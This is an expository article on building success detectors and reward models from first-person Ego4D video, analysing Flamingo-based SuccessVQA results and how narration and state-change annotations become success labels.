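# Reward modelling from unstructured real-world video: success detection in Ego4D and similar footage

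## Success detectors, reward models and first-person video

A reward model is a learned function that measures how well an agent performed a stated task. It takes a record of the agent's behaviour, usually video, and a task description such as "slice the onion", and returns a score or a verdict of success or failure. The agent may be a robot arm, a character in a simulated house or a person. Reward models matter most in reinforcement learning, where an agent improves by trial and error. The reward model scores the trials, and training makes the agent more likely to repeat behaviour that scored well.

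Researchers usually build reward models for physical tasks in simulators and robot laboratories. A smaller body of work uses egocentric video, which is filmed by a camera worn on the head or body and shows the wearer's hands and what they handle. The difficult kind is in-the-wild video, which shows people doing what they would do anyway, with no assigned task, fixed camera or controlled scene. Much of that footage comes from Ego4D, a public collection of 3,670 hours of video.

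### What a reward model does for an agent

If a camera records a robot arm's attempts to slice an onion, a reward model can score each recording, and the scores can be used to train the arm's policy, the rule by which it picks its next movement. The scores can also filter data for behaviour cloning, a simpler training method in which a policy learns to copy demonstrations, including failed ones unless someone removes them. In the DeepMind study *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) ran a reward model over robot demonstrations and trained policies only on the episodes it accepted. A reward model can also replace a human judge when a team compares how many onions two policies slice. In their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) add uses during an attempt, such as catching a failure early enough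 to recover.

A success detector is a reward model with a yes-or-no output, such as whether an onion is sliced. A progress model estimates how far the task has advanced, usually from 0 to 1. A whole onion scores 0, a half-sliced onion around 0.5 and a fully sliced onion 1. The success detector returns the same "no" for a robot arm that never picked up the knife and for one that stopped one cut short. This is Zhang and colleagues' main complaint about success signals. A yes or no at the end cannot show whether a given movement helped, changed nothing or undid earlier work, and in a long task the agent makes many decisions before it receives that result.

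The finer signal is harder to get right, though. A frame showing an onion cut into two halves should get a low score for "slice the onion" but full marks for "cut the onion in half". The right score also depends on what happened earlier, since an empty chopping board may mean that the cook has not started or that the slices are already in the pan. A success detector has the same problem if it is given only the last frame. In practice the two types overlap, since many systems use a detector's estimated probability of success as a rough measure of progress.

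Many recent reward models start from a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video with text and answers in text. A VLM has already trained on a very large number of captioned pictures, so it connects the word "onion" with how onions look before it is given any labelled attempts at a task. Du and colleagues fine-tuned Flamingo, a DeepMind VLM, to answer questions such as "Did the person successfully scoop the ice cream?"

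### Simulators, laboratories and ordinary homes

A simulator stores the position of every object. If the task is to put a cup on a shelf, a line of code can compare two sets of coordinates and judge every frame of every attempt exactly, with very little computation. Zhang and colleagues call this kind of input state access. They consider it practical in simulation and in settings with many sensors, but much less so in open-ended physical scenes, where the relevant quantities are noisy, incomplete or unavailable to a program.

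Even the simulator has this advantage only when somebody can write the task as a condition. In the simulated house that Du and colleagues used, the tasks come from instructions that people made up in their own words. One test task is to arrange four pointy objects in a square, but the instruction doesn't specify how exact the square must be. For tasks like these, human raters watched the episodes and supplied the labels.

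A robot laboratory usually has no stored state from which to read success, but researchers control nearly everything else. The robot experiment by Du and colleagues used one type of arm, a basket with a camera on it, and six tasks: inserting or removing a small, medium or large gear. Human operators recorded 101,789 demonstrations, and annotators labelled each one for all six tasks, marking the frames in which the task was complete. A detector trained on that data needs to recognise only six outcomes, mostly from one angle, and has many examples of each. When the team moves the camera or adds a task, the standard remedy is to label more data and retrain the detector.

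None of this carries over to video of daily life. The camera moves with the wearer's head, and the wearer chooses the tasks and switches between them with no reason to announce either. A single recording may contain hundreds of small actions, each of which could count as a task, and no annotator was present to note which ones succeeded. Objects are also harder to detect in this footage. In *Ego4D*, the journal account of the collection, Grauman, Westbury and colleagues (2025) tested an object detector on its frames across 51 kinds of object that also appear in COCO, a standard set of photographs. The detector scored 20.1 out of 100 on mean average precision, the usual measure, against 39.8 on COCO itself. A success detector working from this footage can therefore fail simply because it has not found the object involved in the task.

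### What Ego4D contains

*Ego4D* (2021), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports 3,670 hours of video from 931 camera wearers in 74 locations across 9 countries, and the journal version repeats those totals. Fourteen teams from universities and laboratories collected the video. Each recruited between 10 and 100 people, who wore a camera for one to ten hours. The largest earlier egocentric dataset had about 100 hours.

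The teams wanted unscripted footage of ordinary activity. They consulted a United States government survey of how people spend their time, recruited participants who would together cover the main categories, and let the wearers choose what to do. The exception was one part of the collection, for which the teams asked groups at five sites to take part in social activities such as board games. The participants include bakers, farmers and carpenters, and the footage shows a good deal of cooking and cleaning. A typical raw video runs from twenty minutes to an hour, and Grauman and colleagues found that most wearers began to forget the camera after five or ten minutes.

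The footage doesn't represent "daily life" evenly. Most wearers lived in cities or college towns, and many were recorded at home because of the pandemic. Short battery life also meant that they tended to record the busier parts of their day. They used seven camera models with different views, which affects how well outcomes can be judged. A GoPro mounted on the head and tilted down captures the hands well, while a heads-up camera such as the Vuzix misses whatever happens close to the body.

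Annotators then narrated all of this video. In Ego4D, a narration is a short timestamped sentence describing what the camera wearer does. The annotator first watches a five-minute clip and summarises it in one to three sentences, then watches it again, pausing to write a sentence for each thing the wearer does. Annotators are told to imagine describing the video over the phone to a friend who cannot see it. Two people narrate each video independently. The narrations total 3.85 million sentences, with 1,772 different verbs and 4,336 different nouns, and average 13.2 sentences per minute. The rate ranges from about one sentence every six minutes for watching television to about one a second for harvesting crops.

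A typical narration is "#C opens the washing-machine", where #C stands for the camera wearer. It records the action, but not whether the wearer was trying to do a load of laundry or whether the clothes came out clean. Grauman and colleagues describe the narrations as a "pre-annotation", useful for sorting and searching the footage and for deciding where to place other labels. They warn that the narrations are not the ground truth for any benchmark.

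The labels that come closest to success belong to a smaller set, which the project made for its benchmarks on forecasting and on hands and objects. These centre on the object state change, a visible alteration of an object by the person handling it. For each narration in the set there is a clip of eight seconds, and annotators add the verb, the noun, the type of change and three marked frames:

- The PRE frame shows the scene before the change. The onion is whole and the knife is above it.
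- The PNR frame, for "point of no return", is where the change begins, as the blade goes in.
- The POST frame comes after the change is complete, with the cut piece lying on the board.

Du and colleagues treated the PNR frame as the moment of success and the frames before PRE as examples of no success yet. This labelling has obvious weaknesses, since a cut has only begun at the PNR frame. Still, no other part of Ego4D's original annotations marks a visible before and after in this much detail.

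The hands-and-objects annotation, which marks the frame where an object changes, covers under 7% of the footage. According to Ego4D's *Updates*, it covered 120 hours in the first release and 243 hours in version 2, released in February 2023. Version 2.1 added the labels from *Ego4D Goal-Step*, which divides longer activities into goals, steps and smaller steps. It has 48,000 step segments over 430 hours, and it labels the wearer's overall goal for 2,807 hours, roughly three quarters of the collection. Version 2.1 is the latest Ego4D release, according to the copy of the project's README on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software.

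### Why builders want this footage

The main reason to look beyond the laboratory, despite these difficulties, is that robot data is slow and expensive to collect. Somebody has to own the robot, set up the scene, steer the arm through the task and reset everything for the next attempt. In *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation*, a survey of work that carries human video over to robots, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) say these requirements limit both the amount and the variety of demonstrations. A person wearing a head-mounted camera can record an hour of handling objects in an hour, while doing tasks such as cooking that they would have done anyway.

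Variety is probably the stronger attraction. The gear dataset has over a hundred thousand demonstrations, but they cover only six tasks. Ego4D shows people cooking eggs in different countries, with different pans, stoves and habits. To recognise a sliced onion in an unfamiliar kitchen, a detector plausibly needs to train on footage from many kitchens, more than any laboratory is likely to build.

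Human video also leaves out much of what a robot needs. It contains no motor commands and does not show how hard the hand pressed. A hand also differs from a gripper, and a camera on a forehead sees the work from a different place than a camera on a robot. Wang and colleagues treat these gaps as the central problem in training a policy from such footage. In principle, the gaps matter less for a reward model, because it has to recognise the result and can ignore the movements that produced it. A sliced onion is sliced whether a person or a robot held the knife. For roughly this reason, Du and colleagues expect reward models to transfer more easily than policies when a task allows many methods and fine visual detail does not matter. Their expectation is reasonable, but none of their experiments applied a detector trained on human video to a robot.

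### Balanced accuracy

Test sets for success detectors often contain many more successes than failures, or the reverse, which makes ordinary accuracy misleading. If 90 out of 100 attempts at slicing an onion succeeded, a model that always answers yes would have 90% accuracy, even though it can't distinguish success from failure.

Balanced accuracy corrects for this. It is the mean of the accuracy on true successes and the accuracy on true failures:

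balanced accuracy = ½ × (successes accepted ÷ all successes + failures rejected ÷ all failures)

The model that always predicts success is right on 100% of the successes and 0% of the failures, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. Always predicting failure also scores 50%, as does flipping a coin, on average. A model that correctly labels 81 of the 90 successes and 6 of the 10 failures has an ordinary accuracy of 87%, lower than the 90% for always predicting success. But its balanced accuracy is (90% + 60%) ÷ 2, or 75%, which correctly ranks it higher.

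The 62% that Du and colleagues report on unseen Ego4D videos is modest against a 50% baseline. It also doesn't show how the errors divide between accepted failures and rejected successes. A detector that accepts 90% of successes and rejects 34% of failures would score 62% while accepting most failures. If those rates were swapped, it would get the same score but reject most successes.

### The order of the work

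To build a success detector from this kind of footage, developers first have to define success for tasks that the wearer never stated. They can then turn narrations and marked frames into labels, but they are likely to have too few examples of failure, because the annotations describe what people did and seldom what they tried and failed to do. They have to find or create more. They also have to choose how many frames the model receives, which part of the video the frames come from, and what signal to train on, which may be success labels or something easier to obtain, such as the order of the frames. If the detector is meant for a robot, they must also decide how much robot video to include. They then test the detector on videos and tasks kept out of training, and the results determine whether they can justify using it to filter a dataset, compare policies or supply the reward that an agent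 trains on.

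## The same model tested in a simulated house, on a robot and on Ego4D

The 62% on Ego4D comes from an experiment in which Du and colleagues trained one VLM on three kinds of video: attempts at tasks in a simulated house, recordings of a robot arm, and clips from Ego4D. The network, the clip length and the form of the question were the same across all three. This makes the experiment a natural way to judge how much harder ordinary footage is, although the three tests also differ in other ways.

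### How SuccessVQA works

Du and colleagues call their method SuccessVQA, after visual question answering (VQA), a standard task in which a model answers a question about a picture or video. Here the model receives a short clip and a question such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" and answers yes or no.

The training data came from longer recordings in which human raters marked whether the task succeeded and, if so, at which frame. When raters disagreed, the majority decided whether it had succeeded, and the median of the marked frames became the point of success. Du and colleagues then cut each recording into consecutive clips of 211 frames, about seven seconds each, and kept one frame per second. This gave eight frames per clip, the length on which Flamingo had originally trained. The correct answer for a clip is "yes" if it ends in a state of success and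 "no" otherwise. For example, if an attempt lasts 21 seconds and the cactus lands in the right place after ten, the answer is "no" for the first clip and "yes" for the other two, because the cactus is still in place when they end.

For the simulated house and the robot, the question was a template with the task filled in. Ego4D has no stated tasks, so an unmodified copy of Flamingo rewrote each narration as a question.

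These experiments used a three-billion-parameter version of Flamingo. Its vision layers turn the frames into numerical features, and its language layers produce the answer. Du and colleagues fine-tuned all the vision layers, including the ones that pass features to the language model, and kept the language layers frozen. They hoped that freezing the language layers would help with unfamiliar instructions, so that a detector trained on arranging objects in a row might also work for arranging them in a circle. They fine-tuned a separate copy for each kind of video.

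A full attempt, or episode, usually contains several clips, whose verdicts have to be combined. In the simulated house, an episode counts as a success if any clip gets a "yes". On the robot, it counts as a success only if the first clip gets a "no" and the last a "yes". The rule for the house lets false positives accumulate. If a detector wrongly accepts 10% of clips from failed attempts, and its errors are independent, it will accept about 27% of failed episodes that are three clips long.

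### The simulated house

The training set for the simulated house contained 546,887 episodes, or 1,421,111 clips, from people and trained agents. DeepMind already had a success detector for this environment, built independently of the Flamingo work. It takes the text and 32 frames from across the episode, and was also trained to tell whether an instruction belongs to an episode or was swapped in from another. Du and colleagues trained this detector and Flamingo on the same data and compared their balanced accuracy on three test sets.

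| Detector | Unseen episodes | New agents, familiar tasks | New agents, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built | 80.6% | 85.4% | 49.9% |
| Flamingo, fine-tuned | 83.4% | 85.0% | 59.3% |
| Flamingo, not fine-tuned | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Human raters score about 88% by the same measure, because they don't always agree with one another. Both detectors come close to human level on familiar tasks. Their scores change little when the attempts come from agents that weren't in the training data, which may go about a task differently.

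Flamingo's accuracy falls from 85.0% to 59.3% on unseen tasks, which include objects, actions and arrangements that the training instructions never mention, such as hitting a candle with a pillow. The purpose-built detector does no better than chance here, and Flamingo is only nine points better. If the human figure of 88% also holds for these tasks, Flamingo covers about a quarter of the distance between chance and human performance, down from about nine-tenths on the previous test set. That test set also used new agents, so the drop is probably due to the tasks themselves.

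Du and colleagues hypothesise that Flamingo's advantage on unseen tasks comes from its language model and broad pretraining. That's plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because the two detectors also differ in architecture and in how they sample the video, and the researchers didn't test a Flamingo whose language layers had also been fine-tuned.

### The robot

In the robot experiment, Du and colleagues kept the same six gear tasks and varied what the camera sees. One test used a camera at the back of the basket, although the detectors had trained only on the front view. Another kept the front camera but added two pegs and a board to the basket as distractions. In the appendix, they also tested how little data the detectors need, using 100 to 200 training episodes per task instead of tens of thousands.

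The purpose-built detector for the robot is a small image classifier that judges single frames, with a separate copy for each task. A single Flamingo model handles all six tasks. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent, listing the small, medium and large gears in that order.

| Test | Detector | Inserting a gear | Removing a gear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual conditions | Purpose-built | 98.0 / 98.4 / 99.1 | 97.3 / 98.7 / 98.4 |
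| | Flamingo | 96.0 / 94.4 / 95.0 | 82.1 / 83.4 / 87.2 |
| Back camera | Purpose-built | 78.0 / 53.1 / 50.9 | 85.8 / 53.8 / 72.8 |
| | Flamingo | 91.0 / 89.8 / 89.7 | 76.7 / 75.9 / 79.4 |
| Distracting objects | Purpose-built | 88.8 / 85.0 / 71.8 | 93.6 / 93.8 / 92.4 |
| | Flamingo | 96.1 / 95.6 / 90.6 | 82.4 / 83.6 / 84.7 |
| 100–200 training episodes per task | Purpose-built | 68.7 / 70.2 / 89.7 | 86.7 / 95.3 / 95.7 |
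| | Flamingo | 77.6 / 85.3 / 93.2 | 70.5 / 86.7 / 87.1 |

Under the usual conditions, the specialist model outperforms Flamingo on every task. Flamingo is clearly weaker at judging removal, which Du and colleagues attribute to having five times as much data for insertion. Because each task is the reverse of the other, a single model may have gained accuracy on one and lost it on the other.

With the new camera angle, the purpose-built detector drops to within four points of chance on three of the six tasks. Flamingo loses between five and eight points on each task and does better than the purpose-built detector on five of them. The distracting objects hardly affect Flamingo. They make the purpose-built detector less accurate, especially on insertion, but it still judges removal better than Flamingo does.

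For the first rows of the table, which cover the usual conditions, the test set contained all the training episodes plus 2,076 that Du and colleagues had held out. Each task had 50,000 to 60,000 test episodes, so the held-out ones can make up only about 4%. The 94 to 96% score on insertion therefore comes mostly from episodes the detector had already seen, and is weak evidence of how well it performs on new ones.

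The low-data test is better evidence on that point, though Du and colleagues designed it for another purpose. It uses the same test episodes, and a detector trained on a few hundred of them can't have seen most of the rest. Flamingo still scores between 70.5% and 93.2%. On three of the six tasks it beats its result with the full training set or comes within two points of it, and on the other three it loses 9 to 18 points. Much of what Flamingo learns about gears in a basket therefore carries over to new recordings of gears in the same basket.

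### Ego4D, and the gap between 99% and 62%

For Ego4D, Du and colleagues took their labels from the PRE and PNR frames and tested on clips from videos kept out of training. Without fine-tuning, Flamingo scored 50%, and four worked examples in its prompt raised that to 52%. After fine-tuning, it scored 99% on the training clips and 62% on the held-out videos.

Du and colleagues call these figures balanced accuracy in their preprint and plain accuracy in the peer-reviewed version. The difference shouldn't matter much, because the two measures are equal when the classes are the same size, and each marked state change supplies one success and, in most cases, one negative example.

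The 99% shows that the network can fit the labels, but most of what it learned in doing so evidently didn't help on other people's videos. At least four explanations fit this result, and we can't distinguish between them from the two numbers alone.

The simplest explanation is memorisation. A network with billions of parameters can learn the right answer for a particular pair of hands over a particular sink without learning what a washed plate looks like. The risk is greater when the training set is small, and Du and colleagues don't state in the paper or its appendix how many Ego4D clips they used. *Transparent and Coherent Procedural Mistake Detection* (Storks, Bar-Yossef and colleagues, 2024) offers a rough comparison. It drew on the same part of Ego4D and kept about 73,000 successful actions after discarding dark, repetitive and otherwise unsuitable clips. If Du and colleagues' set was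 about as large, it was several times smaller than the 1.4 million clips from the house, and it covered much more varied settings.

Some of the labels may also be wrong. During training the network can memorise a wrong label as easily as a right one, so noise need not lower the 99%. In testing, every wrong label counts against a detector that judges the clip correctly. The size of this effect is easy to estimate if the wrong labels are spread evenly and have nothing to do with the detector's own mistakes. With a share *e* of wrong labels and a measured accuracy *m*, the true accuracy is

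(*m* − *e*) ÷ (1 − 2*e*)

For a measured 62%, this gives 65% if one label in ten is wrong and 70% if one in five is. A perfect detector would score 62% only if 38% of the labels were wrong. Mislabelling may well account for some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

The held-out Ego4D videos show unfamiliar kitchens and workshops, and they may also contain actions that the training videos never showed. Du and colleagues mention both when they describe how hard it is to generalise to "completely unseen videos and language tasks". They measured new tasks separately in the simulated house but not on Ego4D, where they would have had to score the held-out clips with a familiar verb and noun apart from the others.

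Finally, the eight frames may not show whether the task succeeded. The wearer may have looked away, a hand may cover the object, or the change may be too small to see. More training would not help the detector judge new clips like these, but it could still label the training clips correctly by memorizing them. A high training score is therefore not evidence that the clips contain enough information to judge success.

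Having people answer the same questions about a few hundred held-out clips could settle much of this. If they scored 95%, the labels and the evidence in the clips would be sound, and the problem would be the detector. If they scored 70%, the detector would already be close to the best possible result. Du and colleagues report no human score for Ego4D. The gap between training and held-out scores on Ego4D also can't be compared with the other two settings, because they give no training score for the house and the robot test mixes old episodes with new.

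### How far the three results can be compared

The model scored 83% in the simulated house, about 95% on gear insertion and 62% on Ego4D, but these differences are weak evidence that more realistic footage lowers its score.

The house and robot scores are for whole episodes, while the Ego4D score is for single clips, because one Ego4D video contains many actions and has no overall task to succeed or fail at. Judging an episode can be harder than judging a clip, since one false alarm in a house episode makes the verdict wrong and a robot episode requires two correct answers. It can also be easier, because a detector that misses the success in one clip may catch it in the next.

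The negatives differ as well. In the house, a negative is an attempt that human raters judged to have failed. On the robot, it is any episode that doesn't go from failure to success on the given task, including episodes where the operator was working on a different gear. In Ego4D, it is the moment before a successful action, such as when a person is about to roll out dough and hasn't failed at anything. A detector might separate these moments from successes by checking whether the hands have reached the dough, which would be of little help in recognising a botched attempt.

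Human accuracy is known only for the simulated house, where the model's 83.4% is less than five points below the raters' score. On Ego4D, the model's 62% might be ten points below what a person could achieve with the same clips, or it might be 30.

The closest match for the Ego4D result is the 59.3% on unseen tasks in the simulated house, since both tests go beyond the tasks in the training data. Flamingo did no better in the house, even with clean, computer-generated images, no head-mounted camera and over half a million training episodes. This suggests that a good part of the difficulty on Ego4D comes from unfamiliar tasks and would remain even if the footage were perfect. The robot results also support this, since Flamingo's score fell by at most eight points with a new camera angle, compared with about 26 points for new tasks in the house. But a second camera on the same basket is a much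 smaller change than a stranger's kitchen, so real footage may well add a difficulty of its own. Measuring that would require a test of familiar tasks in unfamiliar homes, which the experiment doesn't include.

### Newer models

Flamingo dates from 2022, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Ego4D test with a current model. Storks and colleagues came closest when they followed Du and colleagues in turning Ego4D's annotations into a test of success, but they showed the models a single frame and took the success frame from after the state change was complete.

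GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 69.2% on this test when asked directly whether the person had completed the task, but only 55.4% when it first had to generate and answer a series of yes-or-no questions. LLaVA, the best open model, reached 67.8% with self-questioning after Storks and colleagues added sample questions and a way of picking the more relevant ones. Neither model had been fine-tuned to judge success, and both scored above the 50% that Flamingo reached without such fine-tuning.

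However, the comparison makes them look better than they are. Of the 1,000 mistakes in the test, only 194 show the right action before it is complete, as the negatives of Du and colleagues do. The other 806 are mismatches, which show a different action or object, such as someone folding paper when the instruction was to fold a cloth. A model could accept every unfinished action and still score about 90%, as long as it noticed the mismatches. *Mistake Attribution*, by Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), provides 257,584 pairs of instructions and Ego4D clips, but its mistakes are all mismatches.

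Storks and colleagues measured human performance by having three people judge each of 100 test examples. The majority verdict matched the label 72.0% of the time. With so few examples, the margin of error is about nine points either way, and the judges saw a single frame, which shows less than eight would. Even so, the result casts doubt on whether a person would score near 100% on the clips that Du and colleagues used. If human accuracy on those clips were also 72%, Flamingo's 62% would be about halfway between chance and human accuracy.

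On robot video, newer detectors show much the same pattern as the gear experiment. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) reports 95.2% balanced accuracy for a 27-billion-parameter model on 268 held-out episodes, all from one model of robot. *Vision-Language Models for Robot Success Detection* describes a smaller detector that became accurate after a handful of examples from the test setting but transferred poorly between environments. General-purpose models without such preparation do less well. In *OSCAR* (2026), a study of simulated robot video, GPT-5 agreed with human labels on 78 of 100 real robot clips. It rejected 90% of the failures but missed about a third of the successes.

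The most recent evidence on first-person video comes from *EgoActionBench* (2026), which tests the related skill of describing each action and saying when it happens. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, scored 63.6 out of 100, ahead of the other models but well short of the human experts' 83.0. Its largest shortfall was in timing, where it scored 45.5 on the overlap between predicted and actual time spans, against 75.9 for the experts. A model of this standard would probably beat 62% on the original Ego4D test, but difficulty with timing is a handicap when the negative examples come from a few seconds before the success.

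## Turning narrations and state-change marks into success labels

Nobody had labelled the Ego4D footage for whether the wearers succeeded, so Du and colleagues built their questions and answers from the narrations and the PRE and PNR frames, which the Ego4D teams had made for other purposes. This takes almost no extra human work, but the labels mean something slightly different from "the task was accomplished".

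### One clip, from narration to answer

Suppose a camera wearer is serving ice cream, and a narrator pauses the video and writes "The person is scooping the ice cream". In the annotated part of Ego4D, the next annotator gets an eight-second clip centred on the narrator's timestamp, which falls at 4.0 seconds. This annotator reads the narration, plays the clip back and forth, and marks the PNR frame, then a PRE and a POST frame. The marks and labels for this invented clip are as follows.

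| Time | What the camera shows | Mark | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–2.6 s | The wearer takes the lid off the tub and picks up the scoop | | No |
| 2.6 s | The scoop is above the ice cream, with both in full view | PRE | None |
| 2.6–3.7 s | The scoop comes down | | None |
| 3.7 s | The edge of the scoop breaks the surface | PNR | Yes |
| 3.7–5.4 s | The scoop rolls up a ball and carries it to the bowl | | Yes |
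| 5.4 s | The ball is in the bowl | POST | Yes |

Flamingo rewrites the narration as "Did the person successfully scoop the ice cream?" The answer is "yes" for footage containing the PNR frame and "no" for footage before the PRE frame. The 1.1 seconds between the two marks get neither answer, although they may appear before the PNR frame in a "yes" clip.

Because the pairing puts each question once with each answer, a model that read only the question would score 50% on the pairs. The survey *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026) cites evidence that strong models do remarkably well on existing question-answering tests for first-person video when they get only the text of the question or a single frame. A single frame could still be enough to answer the paired questions if it shows whether the scoop is touching the ice cream.

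The two examples also differ in length. At one frame per second, the 2.6 seconds before PRE yield three frames, whereas Flamingo's clips have eight. Du and colleagues don't explain how they made up the difference. If they padded the "no" clips recognisably, the network could have learned to detect the padding. But padding would be just as detectable in new videos, where accuracy was only 62%, so the network probably didn't rely on it much.

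### What the question adds to the narration

The narrator describes what is visible, but the video may not show whether the wearer wanted one scoop or four, or a neat ball rather than anything that would fit in the bowl. Rewriting the narration as a success label adds the word "successfully", which no annotation supports.

Treating a narrated action as a success often does little harm, since scooping ice cream mostly means getting some out of the tub. But the sample narrations in *Ego4D* also include "#c c drops the plate". The same rule would turn this into "Did the person successfully drop the plate?" and label a probable accident as a success.

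The rewriting also changes the tense. "The person is scooping the ice cream" is true as soon as the person starts, even if they give up halfway, whereas "Did the person scoop the ice cream?" is about a finished act. A language model can make this change without any information about whether the person finished.

Narrations also describe very small acts. They average 7.4 words, and a typical one is "#C picks up the detergent", an act that is complete once the bottle leaves the shelf. The larger purpose, doing the laundry, appears only in the narrator's summary of the whole five-minute clip. To detect success at tasks of that size, a developer could turn the summaries into questions, but no frame is marked as the point when the laundry was done.

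### When "yes" means begun

In the invented clip, the PNR frame comes at 3.7 seconds, when the scoop has broken the surface and the bowl is still empty. A clip that ended there would get a "yes". If the ice cream were frozen solid and the scoop stuck at 3.8 seconds, the footage up to the PNR frame would look the same. A detector that has learned to accept the first clip would therefore also accept the start of the failed attempt. This false positive is harmful in robot training, because the robot could get the reward by pushing a scoop into a tub and stopping.

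The obvious fix is to count success from the POST frame. In the invented clip, the 1.7 seconds between PNR and POST would then be labelled "no", giving the detector an example of an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. Ego4D already has these marks, so the fix needs no new annotation.

However, the POST frame is less precise than the PNR frame. According to *Ego4D*, PRE and POST "are not uniquely defined". Annotators could pick any frame before the change and any frame after it was complete, as long as the relevant objects were fully visible. If the ball of ice cream reached the bowl at 4.9 seconds but the wearer's hand hid it until 5.4, the half second in between would be labelled "no" even though the task was finished.

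Long repetitive actions cause more problems. Most PRE and POST frames fall shortly before and after the PNR frame, but some are clustered at the start or end of the clip because the action, such as knitting, began before the clip or continued after it. If the PRE frame is at the start, the clip has no earlier footage to use as a negative, and a POST frame at the end doesn't show a finished scarf. Knitting therefore tends to produce "yes" examples without matching "no" examples, so a model could learn to answer "yes" from the question alone, without using the video.

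### Actions that leave nothing to mark

This method gives no label to tasks such as finding a lost key, holding a ladder steady or checking that the oven is off. These tasks can succeed or fail, but they don't change an object in a way that an annotator could mark. In the training data for Ego4D's state-change recognition test, 21,044 of the 41,085 clips contain no state change.

The choice of footage narrows the range further. The *Ego4D* teams rated each kind of activity from 0 to 3 by how likely it was to involve handling objects, and sampled footage according to these ratings. Watching television got 0 and carpentry got 3. In the resulting footage, "put" and "take" are among the most common verbs. Many of the labels available to train a detector therefore describe simple actions that people rarely fail at, such as picking up a cup.

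Annotators also had to decide what counts as a change, and some of their decisions look doubtful. Escobar, Daza and colleagues (2022), in *Video Swin Transformers for Egocentric Video Understanding @ Ego4D Challenges 2022*, examined clips on which their model disagreed with the labels. One shows two pieces of metal being welded together but is labelled "no state change", even though welding is a clear case of irreversible change. We can't tell from a few examples how common such errors are.

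### Guessing the moment without watching

Ego4D has run a public challenge in which a model must find the PNR frame in a clip. The score is the average error in seconds. Several entries from 2022 show that a program can score well without using the video.

Each clip is centred on the narrator's timestamp, which tends to be close to the action, so the PNR frame usually falls near the middle. Escobar and colleagues found that it clusters about 45% of the way through. When they predicted that point for every clip, their average error was 0.67 seconds, compared with 0.66 seconds for their trained video model. They concluded that the selection of the PNR frame had an "unintended bias".

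In *Exploring State Change Capture of Heterogeneous Backbones*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern and settled on 43%. In *Structured Video Tokens @ Ego4D PNR Temporal Localization Challenge 2022*, Ben-Avraham, Herzig and colleagues (2022) trained a model that also learned from still images of hands and objects, and it performed almost the same as the fixed guess.

| Method | Source | Average test error |
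|---|---|---|
| Always the centre frame | *Ego4D* | 1.056 s |
| Baseline network (I3D ResNet-50) | *Ego4D* | 0.755 s |
| Fixed guess at 45% | Escobar and colleagues | 0.67 s |
| Trained video model | Escobar and colleagues | 0.66 s |
| Fixed guess at 43% | Zheng and colleagues | 0.658 s |
| Trained video model with hand and object images | Ben-Avraham and colleagues | 0.656 s |
| Two trained networks plus the 43% rule | Zheng and colleagues | 0.516 s |

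The last entry, from Zheng and colleagues, won the 2022 challenge. Their networks score many short segments of the clip for whether they contain a point of no return. When more than one segment passes a confidence of 0.7, the method explicitly uses the bias by picking the one nearest the 43% mark. Using the video this way improves on the fixed guess by about 0.14 seconds, though the method still relies partly on that guess.

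The first figure in the table needs some caution. Moving a guess from 50% to 45% of an eight-second clip shifts it by 0.4 seconds, so it can't lower the average error by more than that. The reported drop on the test set is 0.39 seconds, which would require nearly every PNR frame to come before the 45% mark. That doesn't fit with frames clustering around it. The centre-frame figure was probably computed on clips cut in a different way, and the same may be true of the baseline network. *Ego4D* also reports two different errors for another baseline, which combines the SlowFast and Perceiver networks, giving 0.489 seconds in the text and 0.828 in the results table. When Zheng and colleagues trained that combination, they got 0.656 seconds, almost identical to the error of their fixed guess.

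SuccessVQA doesn't require the model to name a frame, and the input doesn't show where in the eight-second window the footage begins, so the model can't use the 45% rule directly. The bias would matter more if a developer gave the detector whole eight-second windows and asked when the task succeeded. Cutting the windows at random offsets would remove most of the bias.

Ben-Avraham and colleagues describe a clip in which the camera wearer held a knife close to a carrot to decide where to cut, and their model wrongly marked that moment as the point of no return. A success detector that made this mistake would count the carrot as cut before anyone had cut it.

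### Other actions in the same clip

Zheng and colleagues counted an average of 3.48 PNR frames per eight-second clip in the training set and 2.73 in the validation set, because people at work do several things in that time and the clips around neighbouring narrations overlap. Only one of those frames belongs to the narration the clip was cut around.

The extra PNR frames are spread fairly evenly over the clip. In the ice cream example, the "no" footage takes up 2.6 of the 8 seconds, so with 2.48 extra frames per clip, it would contain about 0.8 of them on average. Footage labelled "no" will therefore quite often show the wearer completing something.

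The label is usually still correct, because taking the lid off the tub doesn't count as scooping ice cream. This clip is a better negative than footage of someone standing still, because classifying it correctly depends on which action the question specifies.

The label is wrong when the other action in the clip is the same as the narrated one. If the wearer had already served a scoop at 1.2 seconds, the correct answer to "Did the person successfully scoop the ice cream?" would be "yes" for the rest of the clip, including the part labelled "no". This happens often in repetitive work. Crop harvesting has about one narration a second, so about eight actions fall inside a single clip. The label marks whether a particular handful has been harvested, such as the fifth, but the question doesn't specify which one.

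A developer could remove many of these errors by discarding a "no" example whenever a neighbouring narration with the same verb and noun falls inside the example. This would lose some data, mostly from chopping, harvesting and similar work.

### How accurate the narrations are

Most narrations name the right action. In *Action Scene Graphs for Long-Form Understanding of Egocentric Videos*, Rodin, Furnari and colleagues (2023) had annotators check the existing verb-noun pairs in 221 Ego4D clips against the video before adding richer labels, and fewer than 5% of the pairs were wrong. The check covered only actions with a marked state change, which an earlier annotator had already matched to a verb, so the error rate across all narrations may well be higher. Even so, misnamed actions look like a minor source of wrong success labels.

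Timing is a bigger problem, because each narration has a single timestamp, with no start or end. *Egocentric Video-Language Pretraining* (2022), which introduced the EgoVLP model, describes Ego4D's narrations as well aligned with the video compared with those in HowTo100M, a collection of online videos whose text is automatically transcribed speech that often has nothing to do with what the speakers are doing. EgoVLP still has to assign each narration a time window, and bases its width on the average gap between narrations in that video. *Contrastive Language Video Time Pre-training* (2024) instead picks a random start between the previous narration and the current one, and a random end before the next.

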